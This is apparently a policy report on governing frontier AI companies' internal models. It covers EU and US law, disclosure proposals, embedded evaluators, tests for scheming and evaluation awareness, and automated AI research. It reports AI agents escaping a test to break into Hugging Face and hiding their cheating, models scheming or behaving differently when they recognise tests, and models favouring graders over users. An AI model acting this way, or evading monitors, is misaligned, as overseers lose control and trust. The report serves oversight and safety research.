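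The Act also contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper read this exemption narrowly. They think it protects things like models built to study deception, but should not protect the use of AI to speed up the development of a commercial product. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Kwon and Casper say the Act may still cover internal deployment, because this exemption describes work that comes before any deployment.

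The second exemption seems harder for the Commission to overcome in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's models escaped during a test, and Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing. The Commission would have a stronger position if OpenAI had already put the same models to use elsewhere in its business. Kwon and Casper agree with Pistillo's commentary, but they took much of their reading from an earlier version of it, so their agreement adds little support. Pistillo says the whole question is open.

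The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is broader in some respects. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks over a model's entire life, and must report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model. But they must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a model they use only internally, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework.

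The Commission has decided to test its powers anyway. In October 2026 its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny, the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contested the Act's reach.

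According to Faisal, Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or possibly January. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, that would be $300 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

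### Gaps in the rules and proposals to fill them

Kwon and Casper compared the EU and state laws with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps in all of them.

One gap is that neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, so a developer could treat months of daily work as continued testing. The Senate bill is clearer but weaker, since its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. Yet the bill lists scheming and loss of control among the dangers it is meant to address.

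Assessments of internal systems also go out of date. A company might assess a system in January, then spend February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. Each change could look too small to report, but by March the system might be able to do things that nobody had assessed. Public products change in more distinct steps because customers want stable versions.

The last gap is a lack of information, and Kwon and Casper think the problem is circular. Under the Senate bill, officials could demand a developer's code and model, but they would first need to know that the developer had something worth demanding. SB 53's summaries help with this, but California has no independent way to check them.

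Kwon and Casper wrote before the summer's incidents, which make the first two gaps look worse. It is less obvious what the incidents show about the information gap. They became public, but an attack on another organisation leaves evidence with the victim. If a model quietly tampered with its developer's own research, the only evidence would be inside the company.

Charnock and colleagues, who worked at the AI safety research programme MATS, tried to specify what developers should disclose. They included any model that does sensitive work for the developer, such as training or testing other models, even if the public can use it too. This seems better than the usual definition, which covers only models that nobody outside the company can use. A public model can do just as much damage if its developer gives it access to the training system.

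The table gives examples from their four categories, with the companies' likely worries and the precautions that Charnock and colleagues suggest.

| Category | Examples of disclosures | Likely worry | Suggested precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; the share of computing they use | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to speed up | Publish late, or without exact figures |
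| Usage | Which tasks models do; how long they run without human steering | Reveals how the company works | Describe tasks broadly in public and give regulators the details |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors models; how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, avoid detection | Redact public versions and use secure channels |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; who has access | Exposes weak practices | Let outside reviewers keep their findings confidential |

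One proposal selects four priorities from a longer list of disclosures, because companies might resist the full list. A developer would report which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The last item is relevant to how far AI research has been automated. The developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of AI changed significantly.

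The main weakness of this proposal is that it relies on honest reporting. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. I am less confident, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded a late change to SB 53 that exempts false statements a developer made reasonably and in good faith. That is fair to honest companies, but it makes a misleading summary harder to punish. Embedded evaluators could check the claims directly, and Charnock and colleagues also call for stronger outside oversight.

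Besides disclosure, Stix and colleagues had asked companies to test for scheming before using a model internally, limit who could use it, and set up one team to supervise internal use and a separate board to oversee decisions about it. They also proposed emergency plans agreed with governments. They addressed these proposals to companies, and only legislators could make them legal duties.

### The companies' objections

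Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping some of this information secret. A report on internal models could reveal a new training run well before its release, or a use of AI that competitors had not thought of. Kwon and Casper accept that these are legitimate trade secrets, but reply that banks, nuclear operators and drug companies already give regulators confidential information. The US nuclear regulator also keeps inspectors on site. SB 53 partly addresses the concern by keeping its summaries confidential, though confidentiality rules will not protect the reports if someone hacks the agency that holds them.

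The security objection seems stronger to me than the one about trade secrets, because a description of how a company monitors its agents would be useful to a thief and, as Charnock and colleagues point out, to a misaligned model. Charnock and colleagues would keep such details out of public reports and send them to trusted outsiders through encrypted channels. That reduces the danger but creates another place from which the information can leak. But outsiders also find weaknesses. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

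The burden on research is harder to judge. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost of their proposal, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. They expect later reports to reuse material the company already produces. A report every 90 days would probably be a small expense for a company above California's revenue threshold.

Restrictions on the research itself could do much more harm. Kwon and Casper argue that internal models should trigger the same safety requirements as comparable public ones, but I think this is too simple. A researcher testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack may need a version that doesn't refuse, and the OpenAI models that escaped were taking this kind of test. If rules made such tests very difficult, companies might run fewer of them and know less about their models.

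A better rule would regulate the conditions under which companies test their models. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the development of scientific protocols for AI research. A protocol could require a secure environment and live monitoring whenever a company tests a model's hacking ability. MacCarthy and Beier doubt companies will restrain themselves, because each one fears slowing down would let a rival get permanently ahead. A common rule would at least put the same delay on every company it covered.

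Disclosure might also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a developer that has to report every worrying result can avoid trouble by testing less. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential reviews, which would reduce embarrassment but not companies' fear that a regulator will act on what it reads. A legal minimum for testing would counter the incentive to test less more directly.

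### Does anyone else want this oversight?

Some reasons for internal oversight don't depend on catastrophe. Hugging Face would want AI companies to contain their agents even if no AI system could permanently escape human control. Privacy is another reason, since a company can run an unrestricted internal model on its users' personal data. But legislators could address these problems with less burdensome measures, such as privacy law and liability for hacking. The Hugging Face incident has already led to a lawsuit.

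Other parts are clearly specific to catastrophic risk. SB 53's internal-use summaries cover only that risk, so they would be pointless without it. Checks for models that sabotage AI research would also be mostly unnecessary. If the worst result were bad code, the developer would suffer most of the harm and have its own reasons to prevent it.

Until 2026, the people campaigning for this oversight were mostly those worried about catastrophe. Most of the detailed proposals came from AI safety researchers, including those at Apollo and MATS. SB 53 had many other supporters, but they backed the bill as a whole rather than this kind of oversight in particular. Legislators cut the duty to publish internal risk assessments shortly before the final vote, so it evidently lacked backers with enough influence to save it.

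The incidents have prompted some new groups to speak up. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that works on democracy and civil liberties, published two briefs within a week. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) calls on the government to examine "systemic failures" with a view to regulation. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), which followed, asks for safeguards on "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors". The first brief explicitly cites the rogue agents as a reason for the center's interest. A civil-liberties group could also have other reasons, such as concern about surveillance or the concentration of power in a few companies, that would outlast the news about the incidents.

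MacCarthy and Beier call the summer's coverage of human extinction a "distracting media frenzy", yet they want the law to regulate AI development before release. So it is possible to support this kind of oversight while being impatient with talk of catastrophe, though one essay by two writers does not show that many people hold both views.

Support from victims of the containment failures, such as Hugging Face, may matter more. The company's AI policy manager, Ian Reynolds, gave a technical presentation at an event on the failures organised by LawAI, a legal research group, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, gave the keynote. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting because voluntary reports had proven insufficient. LawAI already specialised in the governance of advanced AI, so its support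 is weak evidence of a wider coalition. Hugging Face's participation is better evidence, but speaking at an event takes little effort.

In Olson's terms, companies that host other people's code and data are a promising group to organise, because there are relatively few large ones and each could lose a lot from another escaped agent. They would benefit directly from secure test environments and prompt warnings of an attack, but much less from rules against a model sabotaging its developer's research. Even if these companies campaigned together, the part of internal oversight most specific to catastrophe might therefore gain no new supporters.

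## Tests for loss of control and scheming

Anyone who oversees a company's internal models needs to know what those models could do if they stopped following instructions, and how likely that is. Tests for loss of control and scheming are meant to provide evidence on both questions, but the people who run them disagree about how much the results prove.

### Ability and inclination

A capability test measures whether a model could escape human control if it tried. The tester tells the model to attempt something a runaway system would need to do, such as copying itself to other servers and earning the money to pay for them. Failure is reassuring, provided the model did not deliberately underperform.

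A propensity test measures whether a model tends to deceive people when nobody has asked it to. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, researchers give the model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information. They then add conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to avoid oversight, and watch what the model does. The primer warns that the results are easy to misread, because a model that lies in a staged scene may never lie to a customer.

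If a model could escape but shows no tendency to deceive in tests, the developer still needs strong containment in case the tests missed it. If a model deceives its testers but is too weak to do much damage, the developer has time to find out what went wrong in training.

*SchemeArena* (2026) tests propensity and capability separately. The propensity tests look for the conditions under which a model schemes voluntarily, while the capability tests give the model guidance and measure whether it succeeds. The researchers also checked whether models that reasoned about scheming went on to do it, and whether they ever schemed without such reasoning. This matters because developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The tests covered five models, all now more than a year old, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.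 Another model simulated the output of every tool the agents used, so the tests are easy to repeat, but the agents never acted on a real system.

The best-known results come from Apollo Research, which tested in December 2024 whether models would scheme when given a goal that conflicted with their developers' aims. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Apollo runs each test 300 times per model, and after scheming, o1 kept up its deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions. These results show that o1 could scheme when testers gave it a reason, but not how often it would do so in ordinary work.

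In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which the blog post *When AIs Scheme* calls the most detailed empirical study of AI deception up to then. They tested OpenAI models before and after training that taught them to reason about written principles before acting. Longterm Wiki reports that the rate of scheming fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the study found that the rate of covert actions changed when researchers added or removed a model's reasoning about being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from models getting better at recognising tests.

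### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), gave rates of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The figures come from different models, so they don't show a clear trend. Hobbhahn also reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test, and less common when they added it.

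A hypothetical example shows how recognition can make a good result nearly worthless. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is a schemer. An honest model passes the test 99% of the time, and a scheming model that doesn't recognise the test passes 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which passes is a schemer is:

(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 3.3%

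Now suppose a scheming model recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves like an honest model in those. Its pass rate rises to about 92%, and a pass lowers the tester's estimate of the probability that it is scheming only from 10% to 9.4%. A failure would still raise that estimate to about 47%, so failures remain useful evidence even when passes offer little reassurance.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

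Studies differ on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. In one, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models. In another, the size and direction of the effect varied between models. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model is behaving well only for show because it recognises a test. But companies usually measure awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for signs of it, and the model may recognise a test without writing that down.

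Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, is more pessimistic. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he predicted that behaviour in tests would soon provide "almost no evidence" about behaviour in new situations (Kokotajlo, 2026). He added that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in had apparently received reasonable scores on alignment tests. The studies so far don't support so strong a prediction, but those scores are a good reason not to let a company rely only on passing such tests.

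### Where the tests are required or promised

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to making these tests compulsory. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess, including loss of control, and lists deception among the possible causes of that loss. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act.

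Under the code's rule on risk tiers, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, signatories must define measurable tiers for each risk in terms of what a model can do. They may also consider its propensities, such as a tendency to scheme, but they don't have to. A developer could therefore base its loss-of-control tiers entirely on capability tests.

The code also requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with developers' own safety frameworks, which allow more discretion. Anthropic promises outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an auditor every year and to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

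METR's survey covered the frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Only Google DeepMind, xAI and the South Korean company Naver listed loss of control or misalignment as a danger in its own right. Two others covered a related danger, such as a model that copies itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon listed automated AI research instead, and the other four listed none of these dangers. A company may run tests that its framework doesn't mention, but nobody can hold it to running them.

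Government institutes also test frontier models, mostly through voluntary agreements with developers. In an early post, the UK's AI Security Institute proposed testing a model at intervals throughout its life, for example when it beat all earlier models during training or gained new tools. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, reports that Apollo, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation all lack the time and access to test models rigorously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes the assessment of loss-of-control risk, which suggests that its contributors don't regard the methods as ready.

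### The case for embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model through an external interface shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see through an interface. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

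Embedded evaluators could help with all three problems, because employee-like access would let them examine training records and see how models behave in real work. Apollo had an interest in making this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published it. But Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI, also support the idea and point out that banks and meat producers already accept on-site inspectors.

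METR's first two attempts were small. The first was the three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much evidence that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

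In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators as part of a call to slow AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) followed at the end of the month. Apollo wanted evaluators to take a developer's safety claims, try to confirm or refute them, and publish the results. It warned that the arrangement might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. The next day Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

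1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
2. Strong tests found no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The developer would detect any reasoning about subversion.

Other proposals focus on evaluators' independence. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks companies to give evaluators the same access as senior risk staff. It also asks for editorial control, protection from retaliation, and a ban on payment that depends on the findings. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. They recommend taking serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board and, if that fails, to a government body.

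Companies have legitimate worries about on-site evaluators, who will probably see trade secrets by accident, may uncover something that leads to a lawsuit, and will take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising visitors, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they join a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outside assessors can add independence and expertise, but says they don't replace a company's own safety processes.

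### What OpenAI agreed to

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations. The table gives their tasks and terms. It draws on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the announcement at length, and on the assessors' posts, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

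| Organisation | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess the four claims about subversion | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
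| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests for more access and redact confidential information from Transluce's report. But OpenAI isn't paying Transluce, and the unredacted findings will go to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

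Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

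Mowshowitz thought the pilot was valuable and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but he agreed that it fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The gap between the pledge and the pilot appeared within about two months, which is some evidence that voluntary access depends heavily on what a company finds convenient.

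### Cotra's objection to auditing

Even evaluators with full access might not be able to confirm that a model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. The science of loss of control is very young, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to score well.

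Cotra also thinks that companies' safety claims are too vague to check, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about loss of control. She wants evaluators to spend less effort confirming those claims and more forming hypotheses about risk and finding creative ways to test them. She also wants them to publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that rival companies can copy the methods that worked, outside scientists can join the discussion, and everyone can judge how well the evaluators did.

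Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't oppose outside evaluation and regards verification as a valuable role for later. She disagrees with Apollo mostly about whether anyone can yet state a safety claim precisely enough to check. Apollo's four claims are more precise than most, but an evaluator could refute them much more easily than confirm them. A single log of a model tampering with its monitors would disprove the claim that the model never attempted subversion. Finding no such log proves little if the model could have hidden one or if the evaluator saw only some of the records.

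Nobody knows how to justify certifying a model as free of scheming, so a law that let a company release a model once an auditor had certified it would be premature. Cotra's argument fits much better with a law requiring companies to run tests, give outsiders access and publish the evidence. OpenAI's terms fit that argument poorly because Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about.

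### Insider threats and disobedient agents

Security agencies have reason to want these tests even if they don't believe in an AI takeover, because they already worry about insider threats, meaning people with legitimate access who misuse it. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, described a scheming model as a new kind of insider threat, because it would appear to help while working against the people who relied on it. An intelligence agency that gives a model access to secret files would care about scheming even if the worst result were a leak or a falsified report.

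US officials have shown some sign of interest. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) identifies seven parts of the 2026 US defence bill that deal with AI security hazards in places such as defence and intelligence agencies. But Apollo chose the provisions and has an incentive to present them as relevant to its work. An agency can also protect its own systems by writing tests into its purchase contracts, without a rule that covers every frontier developer. No public record shows a security agency campaigning for such a rule.

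Businesses want agents that do what customers ask. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what they expected a grader to reward over a user's instructions. A bank using such a model might receive work that looked correct but wasn't. Insurers would also want to know how often this happens before insuring against it.

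The AI Evaluator Forum's letter shows that support for outside access extends well beyond people worried about catastrophe. The signatories include Joy Buolamwini, known for research on biased facial recognition, and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group. Rajiv Dattani, co-founder of an AI insurance company, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, also signed. They all signed in a personal capacity, so the letter doesn't commit their organisations. The signatories ask for evaluators across many kinds of risk, so someone could sign to get better tests for bias or harm to children without caring about tests for scheming.

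### The Senate hearing on rogue AI

The clearest evidence of political interest is a hearing that a Senate homeland security subcommittee held on September 30, 2026. Its title was "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, was the chairman, and Andy Kim was the senior Democrat. Hawley said that Altman declined an invitation to testify.

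Three of the five witnesses came from groups that work on catastrophic risk: Kokotajlo, Hobbhahn and METR's president, Chris Painter. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) stressed that policymakers needed facts about what researchers had observed. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that he told senators the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had spent days trying to conceal their cheating. This concealment is better evidence of deception than most propensity tests provide, because nobody staged it.

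Hobbhahn asked for independent evaluations throughout a model's development, closer monitoring, and rules that preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people couldn't clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model produce reasoning that was partly not in English and that people couldn't fully understand. He thought training another model to translate it seemed a very brittle solution.

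Of the two witnesses from other fields, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial control systems, wanted better sharing of information about attacks and a clearer federal contact for companies under attack. The other, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked Congress to consider strict liability for agents that hurt or kill people or damage vital infrastructure. Strict liability makes a company pay even if it was careful. Hawley also favoured liability, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". Liability would give companies a reason to test for harms they could be sued over, but it would do less to address a model that sabotaged its developer's safety research without injuring anyone else.

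Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried about falling behind China and warned that it might not accept similar limits. Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue AI agents operate freely. This dispute mattered more for proposals to slow development than for testing, which can go ahead without a long pause.

The hearing was part of a wider interest in AI risk in Congress. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported plans for a bipartisan briefing two weeks earlier, with Cotra among the speakers. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, found lawmakers of both parties floating proposals as they grew more concerned about developers losing control of their models. The witnesses who asked for scheming tests were also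 the people who would run them. Senators gave up an afternoon for the hearing, which is much easier than voting for a rule that the largest AI companies oppose.

### Would commercial testing cover the catastrophic cases?

Commercial testing would probably find many of the faults these tests look for, because customers lose money when an agent ignores instructions, exceeds its permissions or reports work it hasn't done. Fixing these faults may also make models easier to control. However, commercial testing may miss some of the most dangerous behaviour because it would cost customers very little.

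How much failure is acceptable depends on how a model is used. If a model deceived its user in 0.4% of tasks, the rate Apollo and OpenAI measured after training, a company that ran 10,000 tasks would get about 40 deceptive results. The rate in ordinary work is probably much lower, since the researchers designed their tests to elicit deception. Many businesses would accept that rate and check the important results by hand. A developer that lets the same model train its successor has to be stricter, because one well-placed act of sabotage could affect every later model.

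Commercial tests also measure how a model behaves in the situations a customer expects. A scheming model would have good reason to perform well in those situations to gain more access. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model that recognises tests could look harmless throughout an evaluation and behave differently once in use. More of the usual reliability testing would only add to its record of good results.

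Apollo Research argues that detecting scheming is not central to developing a product or standing out from competitors, and that outside evaluators should therefore pool the expertise. A developer has some commercial reason to look for sabotage, which could ruin its next model. But customers can test only the product they buy, and cannot check what an unreleased model did to the code or data used to make that product.

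## Limits on automated AI research

A model that helps a company build its successor might sabotage the work. Even an obedient model could be dangerous, because it could speed up the work, and the better successor could then speed it up again. Limits on automated AI research are meant to slow this loop so that safety tests, human supervisors and laws can keep up.

### How AI could speed up AI research

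*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, describes a feedback loop in which a company gives research tasks to AI models, in effect adding researchers to its staff. The models improve the methods for training and running models, so the company can run more models on the same computers, or more capable ones, and use them for the next round of research. Better chips could also speed up the loop, but the paper concentrates on software because new chips usually take years to arrive, while a new model can start work almost immediately. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which years of progress take months or less.

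Automated AI research could do the work of far more researchers than the thousands that frontier companies currently employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes models that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

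More researchers don't guarantee faster progress. People find the easiest ideas first, and a huge staff duplicates a lot of work. Experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion.

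The paper borrows a simple model from economics to show how the balance could go either way. The model assumes that AI does all the research and ignores shortages of computing power and data. If A is the quality of a company's AI software, then:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ (lambda) measures how much additional researchers contribute, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The loop accelerates if λ is larger than β and fades if it is smaller.

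Averaging estimates for three fields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A takes (1/2)^0.39, or about 76%, as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

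Swapping the two numbers, so that λ = 1.01 and β = 1.40, makes each doubling take about 31% longer than the one before. The first four take 4.5, 5.9, 7.7 and 10.1 months. Nine doublings take about twelve and a half years, and by then progress is less than a tenth as fast as at the start. AI still does all the research, but the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the workforce.

The evidence points weakly towards acceleration. The central estimates of λ divided by β run from 1.2 to 1.9 across the three fields, and anything above 1 means acceleration. However, the 90% ranges for two of the fields extend well below 1. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, so they may include gains that came from hardware rather than software. On the other hand, most of them leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training run, which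 could make them too low.

Some models imply that capability would grow towards infinity by a fixed date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that this can't happen unless the generation time, the time it takes to go round the loop once, shrinks towards zero, which he considers highly unlikely. But growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time, if each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last. A rule that lengthened each round would therefore slow the loop, but growth might still be faster than exponential.

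### Why laws could come too late

Legislatures work on a much slower schedule. The audits in Illinois's SB 315 begin in 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed the law. In the accelerating example, AI progress would be ten times as fast by then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the same point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

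Some protections would also fall behind even if governments reacted quickly. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. At AI companies, people who do less of the research lose the practice they need to spot mistakes in it. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

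### What the companies' figures measure

Whether the loop has started is partly a question of fact, and AI companies hold most of the evidence. Anthropic points out in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks measure what models can do, which doesn't show how much the models speed up AI development.

The table gives the main figures for 2026. Chan and colleagues collected Anthropic's figures on approved code and supervision, and quote Google's description of its own AI use. The figure for output per engineer comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The OpenAI entry comes from GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper.

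| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI wrote over 80% of approved code in May, up from low single digits in January 2025 | Who wrote the code, not how much it mattered |
| Anthropic | A typical engineer produced eight times as much code as two years earlier | Volume of output |
| Anthropic | AI did 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March | Work done without close guidance |
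| OpenAI | As of September, AI systems routinely completed research tasks that would take staff days | Length of the tasks, not how often AI succeeds |
| Google | Staff use AI in almost all coding, technical design and work on research ideas, to different degrees | How widely staff use AI, not how much of the work it does |

None of these figures measures the speed of research, and a company can automate most of its coding without speeding up research much. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time on a project and AI makes it eight times as fast. The project then takes 65% of its original time, so it goes only about 1.5 times as fast. The models also still fail at some of the work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

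Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, gave an interview that came out in late November. He named recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as an important reason for the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An executive's remark is weak evidence, however, and it doesn't show how large the effect was.

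The best outside evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. Its staff reviewed internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result: Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from continuing over the next year.

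The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers, which is plausible, but the redactions prevent the public from checking the most important public study of the question.

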